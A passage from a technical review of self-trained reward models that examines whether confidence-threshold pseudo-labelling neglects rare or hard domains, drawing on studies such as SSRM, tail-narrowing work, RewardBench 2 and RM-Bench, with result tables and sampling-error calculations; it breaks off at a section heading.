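In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold on all five datasets, but the weakest group's accuracy rose steadily only on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When the classifier answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the weakest group and from 77% to 95% in the next weakest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the weakest group started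 below 50% and got worse, as the theory predicts. On the other three datasets, the weakest group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It had started above 50% in two of them, but the distributions were lopsided, so the rule did not apply. A developer therefore can't assume that a domain is safe to filter just because the model does better than chance on it.

### Separate thresholds for each group

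Even an easy domain can have a low acceptance rate because it is rare. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Spread Spurious Attribute* that classifiers become confident sooner about examples from large groups, because those examples contribute to more training updates. If every group has the same confidence threshold, the large groups then supply most of the pseudo-labels, which makes the imbalance worse.

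Their remedy is to give each group its own threshold. They fix the threshold for the smallest group and count how many of its examples pass. They then set every other group's threshold so that about the same number pass, after allowing for the labelled examples each group already has.

They tested this on the same celebrity photos, grouped by hair colour and gender. The hair colour was known, and the classifier had to predict the gender. Blond men were the rare group, at 0.83% of the unlabelled photos. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on blond men.

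| Labelled photos of blond men | No pseudo-labels | One threshold | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 70.4% | 76.4% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Group thresholds added more than seven points in both cases. With only eight labelled photos, ordinary pseudo-labelling slightly lowered accuracy for blond men while raising it for every other group.

However, group thresholds lowered accuracy in the other three groups compared with a single threshold, by 3.6 to 8.9 points in the smaller experiment and 1.6 to 4.7 points in the larger one. In the smaller experiment, a single threshold kept about 105,000 photos, 0.68% of which the classifier labeled as blond men. Group thresholds raised that share to 29.5%, mainly by discarding almost all the other photos, and left only about 2,400 photos for training.

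Under the single threshold, the classifier counted more blond women than the pool contained, so at least 104 of them were men. This part of the original problem would not arise with prompt domains, because a reward model's labels don't change which domain a pair belongs to.

In the two-domain example, the rule of Nam and colleagues would keep 200 pairs from each domain and discard 6,100 mostly correct chat labels. A developer could instead lower B's threshold to about 0.6, which would raise its acceptance rate to roughly A's 70% and return its share of the kept pairs to 10%. But 37% of B's kept labels would then be wrong, compared with 29% at a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold works better in a rare but easy domain, where the model is often right even when its confidence is low, than in a hard domain, where it mostly adds doubtful labels.

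Xu and colleagues fit separate cut-offs for a reward model, although for individual users instead of domains. They note that earlier methods, including SSRM, apply one pseudo-labelling rule to all users. Their PerSPL method uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how often that user preferred an answer with a given score. It then labels single answers as good or bad only when this estimate is far enough from 50%, and refits the estimate as the reward model changes.

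PerSPL was more accurate than seven other methods on four benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, which has real users, its accuracy was 83.0% for users seen in training, compared with 81.3% for LoRe, which uses the same type of reward model. However, PerSPL also trains on unlabelled answers and adjusts the scores to make them comparable across prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate cut-offs.

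Calibrating each domain in this way would make the labels cleaner but could shrink a hard domain further. In the two-domain example, the reward model is overconfident about B. If a pair's label needed at least an 80% true chance of being correct, about 7,240 pairs from A would pass but only 8 from B. Calibration is also hardest to fit in rare domains, where it matters most, because they have few labelled pairs.

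Setting a quota for each domain avoids the question of where to set the confidence threshold. *RISE* (2026) trains vision-language models, which take both images and text, on questions that the models write themselves. The questions drifted towards skills such as counting and mathematics, where rewards came more easily. *RISE* therefore draws roughly equal numbers of pseudo-labelled questions from each of six skill categories. A quota guarantees each domain a share of the training examples but doesn't ensure that their labels are correct.

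### Tail narrowing in self-improving policies

Some of the clearest evidence about selection comes from policies trained on their own solutions to problems with known answers. These studies filter solutions by the final answer, not by confidence. Almost every solution that passes reaches the right result, so wrong labels can't explain an imbalance in the solutions kept.

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) had language models write eight solutions to each math problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them, repeating this over several rounds. The models wrote many correct solutions to easy problems and few or none to hard ones, so the training data became easier than the original problem set. Ding and colleagues call this gradual loss of hard problems tail narrowing. Most of the improvement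 came in the first round, and progress stalled after the third.

Llama2-7B found a correct solution to only 52.6% of the problems, and Llama3-8B to 68.6%. Compared with fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the dataset, self-improvement raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 57.5% to 59.1%, but lowered it on MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, from 15.0% to 11.7%. Of the other three models, Mistral-7B got worse on both sets, while Llama2-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B improved on both.

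Adding solutions to the missing problems helped, which supports the idea that their absence was part of the trouble. Up to 128 extra attempts at each hard problem raised Llama2-7B's coverage to 80.7% and its average accuracy on the three kinds of problem it trained on from 21.5% to 23.8%, but this took about seven times as many attempts overall. Showing the model the opening steps of a known solution gave similar coverage (82.0%) and raised accuracy to 25.9%, with less than a quarter of the attempts.

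When the model saw the whole known solution first, it solved 99.9% of the problems, but its accuracy after training reached only 24.3%. Ding and colleagues found that models given full solutions tended to skip reasoning steps. A response with a correct final answer can therefore still be a poor training example.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found the same pattern in vision-language models solving math problems that include pictures. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the self-generated data the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent. Over successive rounds, the share of problems that the model always solved grew, while the share that it solved a quarter of the time shrank. Guo and colleagues call this the "Matthew effect",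 the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. The solutions also deteriorated. On the hardest level, their average length fell by 56.5% over five rounds, until they were shorter than the solutions to easy problems.

*Better, Faster* (2026) and *Learn to Think* (2026) have since found that easy problems also dominate the self-generated data of newer reasoning models and of other models that work with images.

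### Four ways to restore the balance

Guo and colleagues tried four remedies:

- Threshold clipping keeps at most four correct solutions per problem, which trims the easy problems.
- Repeat-based padding copies the correct solutions until every solved problem appears equally often.
- Adaptive-weighted resampling gives a problem one more attempt for every attempt that failed.
- Guided resampling starts new attempts partway through an earlier correct solution, for problems with few correct solutions.

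They tested these on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B, with 8 or 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the difference in average accuracy after the last round, in points, from ordinary self-improvement with the same number of attempts. The average covers one test set similar to the training data and two others.

| Method | Qwen, 8 | Qwen, 16 | InternVL, 8 | InternVL, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold clipping | +0.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | −1.7 |
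| Repeat-based padding | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Adaptive-weighted resampling | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Guided resampling | +1.4 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 |

Padding and guided resampling helped in all four settings, by about 1.7 points on average. The other two methods made InternVL worse when it had 16 attempts. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 3.86 points, which matches the gain from choosing the best method in each setting and counting only the test set that resembles the training data.

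Padding changed the data most visibly. For Qwen with 16 attempts, it cut the easiest level's share from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. But padding only makes existing solutions count more often, so it adds no new information and can't help with a problem the model has never solved. Guided resampling can't help with those problems either, because it needs a correct solution to start from.

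*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) shows how much that limitation can matter. It reports how often policies trained on more varied samples of their own programs solved a problem at least once in 64 attempts. On medium problems from the OJBench benchmark, one version of the method raised this rate from 18.5% to 29.3%. On the hard problems, it raised the rate only from 2.0% to 2.4%. The rate didn't improve on easy problems from another benchmark because the original model already solved 97.7% of them.

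Selection can also favour hard prompts if the filter discards easy ones. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) trains a multimodal model on corrected drafts and skips drafts that a critic already rates as satisfactory. Prompts with low initial scores improved a lot, while those with high scores lost between 1 and 4 points out of 100. *UniEvo-VL* notes that low-scoring prompts also had more room to improve. Chance may also contribute, because prompts grouped by a noisy first score tend to score closer to the average when measured again.

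Neither Ding and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues trained a reward model, which differs from a policy in two relevant ways. First, a policy can fail to find any correct solution, while a reward model that picks between two answers always produces a label and is right half the time by guessing. Hard domains can therefore stay in the reward model's training data but with many wrong labels, since there is no answer key to filter them out. Second, an easy problem can supply eight correct solutions, while an easy preference pair supplies only one label, so the imbalance in these studies could be larger than in a reward model with a fixed pool of pairs.

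### Can easy data make up for the missing hard data?

Losing hard examples matters less if easy ones teach the same skills. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, argued that they often do. They tested language models that answer questions, mainly Llama-2-70B, and compared the gain on hard questions from easy training examples with the gain from hard ones:

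supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

The share of the gap recovered has the same form as the benefit ratio. It was usually between 70% and 100%, on questions that ranged from school science to university-level mathematics and physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. For university questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

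They also found that easy examples could be better than hard ones when the hard ones had more wrong labels. In a test where hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results once 10% of its labels were wrong. In the two-domain example, B's labels at a threshold of 0.8 are wrong about eleven times as often as A's, so by the same reasoning, excluding most of B's labels may be the right choice.

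In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models themselves transfer from easy problems to hard ones. They trained reward models to judge solutions to the three easier levels of MATH, then used them on the two harder levels. Generator models wrote many solutions to each problem, and the final answer was chosen by vote. Weighting the votes by reward scores improved accuracy over an unweighted vote, and the gain was larger on the hard problems. In a similar programming test, a reward model trained only on introductory tasks chose the best of 16 programs, and the larger generator's average accuracy on competition tasks rose from 4.4% to 10.0%. These reward models learned from outside labels, so the results don't show whether the transfer survives self-training.

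The gains were smaller when the reward model was used to train a policy. PPO raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.1% when it used easy problems and an answer check, and to 14.9% when it used problems of every level and the reward model. The test had roughly 270 hard problems, so the difference between 14.1% and 14.9% is about two problems. On a second dataset, DPO on easy problems raised accuracy on hard ones from 14.9% to 16.0%. Extending DPO to all problems lowered it to 10.7%, even though PPO did well with the same range of problems. A reward model can therefore be useful for ranking solutions to hard problems but still work poorly for training on them.

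Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged both studies. They argued that earlier work had measured difficulty for people, which says little about difficulty for language models. They instead estimated it from the test results of thousands of models, using a formula much like Bradley–Terry:

P(model answers correctly) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the question)

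One study split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, and at large gaps accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Training only on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones.

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models that answer questions, not reward models, and some of their training sets were tiny, such as the ARC science questions, with 117 examples per level. The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. GRPO transferred best, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, was the only method that did not improve results on the larger problems.

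Another argument for confidence thresholds is that if hard pairs fail the threshold early and pass it later, self-training works roughly like a curriculum that starts with easy material. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared easy-first training with a random mix on logic puzzles, using no outside labels. Models that saw the easier puzzles first averaged 44.8%, compared with 41.2% for the mix and 31.0% before training. Easy-first training also helped when the labels were correct, so the benefit is not specific to self-training. The benefit also depends on the model eventually training on harder material, which a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee.

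The value of including hard data depends largely on how accurately it can be judged. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained policies on problems with either easy- or hard-to-verify answers. When an answer verifier supplied the rewards, training on the easy-to-verify problems gave better results (39.6% against 35.7%) because the rewards were more accurate on those problems. When a language model was the judge, the hard-to-verify problems gave better results (43.4% against 41.2%). In the two-domain example, B's pairs would be worth restoring if a better judge labelled them, even if the reward model's own labels were not worth keeping.

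Most of these studies test transfer from easy to hard versions of similar tasks, not from one subject to another, such as chat to law. Training on easy legal pairs might help with hard legal pairs, but only if enough of the easy pairs pass the confidence threshold.

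## How is reward accuracy measured domain by domain?

To find out whether self-training neglects a domain such as law, researchers need a separate accuracy for that domain, measured against labels that the reward model did not produce. Benchmarks for reward models supply such labels. Each item contains a prompt, a chosen answer and at least one rejected answer, and the reward model gets the item right if it gives the chosen answer the highest score:

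accuracy in a domain = items where the chosen answer scores highest / all items in the domain

Measured accuracy depends heavily on who or what chose the preferred answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that people agreed only about 63% of the time on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm. At that rate, even a perfect model could match one person's choice on at most about 75% of pairs. *RewardBench*, the test in the SSRM experiments, therefore uses pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

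The scores below come from reward models that learned from outside labels. They show how much accuracy varies between domains before any self-training.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench, released in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so they are unlikely to be in a reward model's training data.

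| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Math | 183 | Solves the problem | A majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | Helps or refuses, as appropriate | Written rubrics and people |
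| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | Nobody, because the wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several correct answers | A person |

In the first five domains, the reward model picks the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. These scores aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs. A model that picks the right answer for 66% of prompts ranks it above a randomly chosen wrong answer between 66% and 89% of the time, depending on how many wrong answers it ranks above the right one when it fails.

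Ties has its own scoring rule for prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A model does better if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if its scores for the correct answers differ by less than the gap between the correct and wrong answers. No other part of the benchmark penalises strong preferences between equally good answers.

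The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one focus prompt.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models judge content or style. It has 129 chat prompts, 529 math prompts, 228 code prompts and 441 safety prompts. Reward models compare pairs of answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In math and code, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In chat, it inserted factual errors into its own correct answers. A reward model therefore can't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger language model.

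Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

One of their examples is a question about Schrödinger's cat. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly used "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

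A judge that always preferred the more elaborate answer would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, but it would consistently push a policy toward more elaborate answers, regardless of correctness. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the 2024 tests, averaged 70.1% but got only 28.4% on Hard math and 30.7% on Hard code.

### How far the average hides the weakest domain

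The next table shows scores on RewardBench 2 from Malik and colleagues. The last column is the average minus the weakest domain.

| Model | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 17.8 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
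| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 17.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 34.6 |

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for all 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. QRM-Gemma and Claude Opus 4 have nearly the same average score, but QRM-Gemma scores 6 points higher on safety and 5 points lower on precise instruction following.

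Newer RM-Bench scores appear in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), alongside that of the 2024 leader.

| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-14B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 | 76.1 | 15.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 76.4 | 94.1 | 77.0 | 92.7 | 85.0 | 8.6 |

From the first model to the last, accuracy rose by 33.5 points on math and only 6.9 on chat, and it fell by 3 on safety. Math was one of the two hardest domains for the 2024 model and is the easiest for BR-RM. A domain's difficulty therefore depends on the reward model, so a study of self-training has to measure difficulty on its starting model.

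An average can also rise while accuracy in one domain falls sharply. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) further trained a judge built on Qwen3-14B, using verified judgements of chatbot answers. Its RewardBench 2 average rose from 67.1% to 67.4%, but its safety accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. Gains of 2 to 10 points in the other five domains offset this loss in the average. The labels came from outside the judge, so pseudo-labelling mistakes can't have caused the drop. A short round of training on 900 pairs from other RewardBench 2 items reversed much of it, raising safety accuracy on a held-out set from 54.0% to 78.6%.

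### Why results from mathematics did not carry over

Researchers often develop reward models on math, where answers are easy to check. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether conclusions from math hold in the 14 domains of MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions that includes law and health. The paper compares discriminative and generative versions of two kinds of model. Outcome reward models judge a whole solution, while process reward models score every step and, in this study, use the lowest step score to rate the solution.

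The main test was best-of-N, in which the reward model picks one of N solutions and is marked correct if that solution has the right final answer. Unlike accuracy on preference pairs, this score depends only on which solution the model ranks highest.

In math, both generative models beat both discriminative ones, and the discriminative process model beat the discriminative outcome model. Across the 14 domains, the generative outcome model did best, the two discriminative models were about equal, and the generative process model did worst. On separate medical and legal exam questions, generative models did much better than discriminative ones when the small model SmolLM3-3B wrote the solutions.

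Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to length. Questions outside math led to longer solutions, which give a process model more chances to reject a good step. If it accepts each good step 98% of the time, independently, it accepts a correct 5-step solution 90% of the time but a correct 30-step solution only 55% of the time. Process models are also trained on data that labels every step after the first mistake as wrong, so they miss solutions that recover from an error. However, using the average or the last step's score instead of the lowest made little difference, so this labeling may matter more than how the scores are combined.

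Another explanation is label noise. People labelled the steps in the math data, but Llama-3.1-70B labelled them for the 14 domains. When Lee and colleagues flipped some step labels in the math data, the discriminative process model got much worse. The generative one did not, so noise alone can't explain its poor results elsewhere.

For the generative process model, Lee and colleagues point to a filter on the training data. Another language model wrote a check of each solution, and they kept the check only if its verdicts agreed with the known labels. For a process model, the verdict on every step had to agree, rather than the single verdict needed for an outcome model. This rarely happens in long solutions, so the filter removed most of them. The generative process model improved least in the domains where the filter changed the lengths most (a correlation of −0.63). A confidence threshold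 can have a similar effect on a hard domain, although this filter used outside labels instead of confidence. The evidence is not conclusive, because a looser filter and cleaner labels let more solutions through without improving the model.

The same experiments offer some evidence of transfer between domains. Discriminative models trained on a single domain did much worse in that domain than models trained on all 14, while generative models did only slightly worse. The models trained on all domains also had far more data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of transfer from that of data quantity. *ContextPRM* (2025) reports more encouraging results for process models, with consistent gains outside math after training one to judge whether each step follows coherently from the context instead of whether the step is correct.

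### Sampling error

A benchmark samples only a few of the prompts in a domain. For accuracy p on n independent prompts, the 95% margin is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 7.9 points either way on RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts and 3.9 points on its 529 math prompts. BR-RM's scores of 76.4% in chat and 77.0% in code are therefore too close to show which domain is harder for it. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 prompts per domain. Rare domains are the least likely to have that many, although *LegalRewardBench* comes fairly close with 1,331 legal pairs.

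Self-training studies compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. This makes real gains easier to detect, because prompts that both versions get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose 12 of the 129 chat prompts go from wrong to right after self-training and 6 go from right to wrong. The gain is 4.7 points with a margin of error of 6.4 points, so it could be chance. The same proportions on 529 math prompts would give the same gain with a margin of 3.2 points, so the gain would be unlikely to be chance. This calculation requires per-prompt results, not just totals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page has them for 188 models.

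RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt don't amount to nine independent tests. *RM-OPD* (2026), which trains generative reward models, counts 4,761 math samples in RM-Bench, or nine for each of the 529 prompts. The equivalent count for chat is 1,161, which would shrink the margin from 7.9 points to 2.6. But a model that doesn't know a fact will tend to fail several comparisons on the same prompt. If results on one prompt have a correlation of ρ, then

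effective number of comparisons = total comparisons / (1 + 8ρ)

If the correlation between results for the same prompt is ρ = 0.5, the 1,161 chat comparisons give as much information as about 232 independent ones, and the margin of error is 5.9 points. If ρ = 1, they give only as much as 129. A simple way to account for this correlation is to average the nine results for each prompt first, then calculate the margin from the variation between prompts.

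Testing more domains makes a false alarm more likely. With independent tests in 14 domains, there is a 51% chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the 95% level even if nothing has changed in any of them. Retraining the same model with a different random seed also changes its scores. The margins above don't include this variation, so a study needs several training runs as well as enough prompts.

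### What a study of self-training should report

Six measurements, taken for each domain and repeated in every round where they can change, would show whether a domain falls behind and why.

- **Accuracy before and after.** Baseline accuracy and accuracy after each round, on the same trusted test set, show whether the domain gained or lost. They don't show the cause.
- **Accuracy with full true labels.** One training run with every label shows how much the domain could have gained, and the benefit ratio requires it. SSRM's Gemma model did worse than chance on Chat Hard even with all the original labels, so a low score there after self-training wouldn't by itself be a sign of neglect.
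- **Pseudo-label accuracy.** This is the share of kept pseudo-labels that match hidden true labels. Test accuracy can't replace it, because the filter doesn't keep a random sample. In the earlier two-domain example, the labels kept from B were more accurate than the model was on B as a whole.
- **Acceptance rate.** Accurate pseudo-labels are of little use if there are hardly any, as with B at the highest threshold.
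- **Calibration.** Comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether a threshold of 0.8 means the same thing in law as in chat. It also indicates what a different threshold would do, which the acceptance rate at one threshold can't.
- **Accuracy on the policy's current answers.** A fixed test set can't reveal mistakes on kinds of answers that the policy has only recently begun to write.

Accuracy before and after self-training doesn't show why a domain failed to improve. Suppose two domains both stay at 60% accuracy. In one, the filter keeps 5% of the pairs, and 90% of their labels are correct. In the other, it keeps 60% of the pairs, but only 60% of those labels are correct. A lower threshold might help the first domain, while the second needs a better judge.

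Measuring calibration requires two figures. The first compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The second, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC alone isn't enough because a model can rank its verdicts well and still be overconfident about all of them. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80 on RewardBench 2 but only 0.58 on LLMBar, whose pairs contain misleading surface cues. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore remove many of the judge's mistakes on RewardBench 2 but few on LLMBar.

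The results of Malik and colleagues are one reason to measure reward accuracy on the policy's current answers. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated closely (0.87) with how well each model chose among 16 answers from a fixed policy. The scores were much less predictive of results from PPO training, during which the policy's answers change. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some of the top scorers produced poor ones because they came from a different base model than the policy. Measuring accuracy on current answers is even more important in self-rewarding studies, where it is called self-reward fidelity when the judge and the policy are the same model.

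### Choosing the domains

A domain label can be too broad. RM-Bench's safety domain combines 284 harmful prompts that a model should refuse with 157 harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted the training pairs of a Gemma 2 9B reward model to reduce its preference for long answers. Their results look very different depending on how finely one divides the benchmark:

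| Part of RM-Bench | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 |
| Safety | 94.5 | 88.4 | −6.1 |
| Harmless prompts only | 87.8 | 72.2 | −15.6 |
| Harmless prompts, Easy comparisons | 96.3 | 52.2 | −44.1 |

On harmless prompts, the right answer is a helpful reply and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter. A model that learns to penalize length can therefore start to score refusals above helpful replies. Wang and colleagues traced most of the collapse to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. The Easy score also varied a lot across five training seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

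Smaller domains have larger margins of error, so splitting every domain as finely as possible isn't practical. A reasonable compromise is to split a domain when its right answers have opposite features, as with refusals and helpful replies, and to choose the split before looking at the results.

Some weaknesses appear across subjects. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers in which only one suits the particular user. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2, picked the right one 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the topic. The best result of any model on any topic was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Most of these tests gave the model no information about the user, so many of the errors were unavoidable and are not evidence of neglect.

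A benchmark's design can also favour long or short answers. In open preference datasets, people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite, so a test set drawn from the same data would favour models that prefer longer answers. RM-Bench slightly favours short answers in chat, even when both answers have the same style. Its detailed wrong answers in chat average 406 tokens (word pieces) and its detailed right ones 351, while in math the averages are nearly equal, at 504 and 500. A reward model whose preference for long answers grows during self-training could therefore lose accuracy in chat but not in math, even if it judges chat content as well as before. Reporting Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy separately for each domain helps to distinguish a stronger length preference from worse judgement of content.

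## Do self-trained reward models fall behind in some domains?

The most detailed evidence comes from SSRM, because He and colleagues scored every version of their models on the four categories of RewardBench: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety (harmful requests) and Reasoning (mathematics and code). For two of the three models, these versions include one trained on all the original labels, so a benefit ratio can be calculated for each category.

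These results are more informative about hard domains than about rare ones. He and colleagues don't report how much of their training data resembles each of the four categories, so we can't tell which are rare.

### Benefit ratios for SSRM

He and colleagues don't give benefit ratios themselves. The last column of this table applies the formula to their published accuracies.

| Model and domain | Seed labels only | After round 3 | All true labels | Benefit ratio |
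|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Chat | 90.78 | 94.41 | 94.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 35.96 | 35.65 | 37.50 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2B, Safety | 31.38 | 53.79 | 61.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2B, Reasoning | 51.61 | 66.33 | 68.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chat | 96.09 | 98.32 | 98.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, Safety | 62.37 | 85.68 | 88.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, Reasoning | 76.11 | 93.57 | 92.07 | 1.09 |

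At first sight, the weak domains benefited less. In both models, Chat Hard has the lowest ratio, and the two domains with the highest baseline accuracy, Chat and Reasoning, have higher ratios than Safety and Chat Hard, although Llama's ratios for Chat (0.89) and Safety (0.88) are nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency among image classes.

In points, however, Safety gained the most in both models, and Llama gained more on Chat Hard (18.4) than on Reasoning (17.5) or Chat (2.2). The gap between Llama's accuracy on Chat and on Chat Hard shrank from 55 points to 39. Someone who cares about absolute accuracy in the worst domain would conclude that self-training helped Llama where it was weakest.

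Gemma's ratio of −0.20 is weak evidence of harm. RewardBench has 456 Chat Hard pairs, so a fall of 0.31 points is only one or two pairs, and training on all the true labels would have added only seven correct pairs. Llama's ratio for Chat is just as fragile, because self-training added eight correct pairs and full labels would have added nine.

The ratios also depend on when training stops:

| Model and domain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
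|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Chat | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.20 |
| Gemma-2B, Safety | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2B, Reasoning | −0.60 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chat | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chat Hard | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, Safety | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, Reasoning | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.09 |

If He and colleagues had stopped training Llama after the second round, Chat Hard would have had the highest ratio and Chat the lowest. Gemma lost 10 points on Reasoning in the first round and gained 27 in the second. The paper gives one set of scores per model, so it's unclear which of these changes would happen again with a different random seed.

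The results are much better than the theory of Zhu and colleagues would suggest. Suppose each domain had a quarter of the seed labels and a quarter of the unlabelled pairs. At 95% confidence, as in the earlier example, their proxy for the benefit ratio would be negative for baseline errors above about 2% for Llama and 1% for Gemma. Every domain in the table exceeded these thresholds, yet seven of the eight ratios are positive. One likely reason is that the proxy ignores what Gemma and Llama had already learned from pretraining.

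### Self-training compared with more human labels

He and colleagues also trained Llama without self-training on a quarter of the true labels, four times as many as in its seed set. They did this to explain why they had given Llama so few seed labels, but the result is also useful for testing whether self-trained reward models neglect some domains.

| Domain | 1/16 of labels | 1/16 of labels, then self-training | 1/4 of labels |
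|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.09 | 98.32 | 98.04 |
| Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 59.21 |
| Safety | 62.37 | 85.68 | 84.37 |
| Reasoning | 76.11 | 93.57 | 93.26 |

In every domain, three rounds of self-training helped Llama about as much as quadrupling the human labels. The two scores are identical on Chat Hard, the weakest domain. If pseudo-labels had been a poorer substitute for human labels there than elsewhere, the self-trained model should have scored lower.

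This comparison avoids a problem with the benefit ratio, which doesn't account for the last few points of improvement from full labels being harder to gain in some domains than in others. Llama needed all 700,000 labels to reach 65% on Chat Hard, but with a quarter of them it slightly exceeded its full-label accuracy on Reasoning. A lower ratio for Chat Hard may therefore mean only that the domain takes more labels to learn, regardless of who supplies them.

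### PairRM and the conflict over answer length

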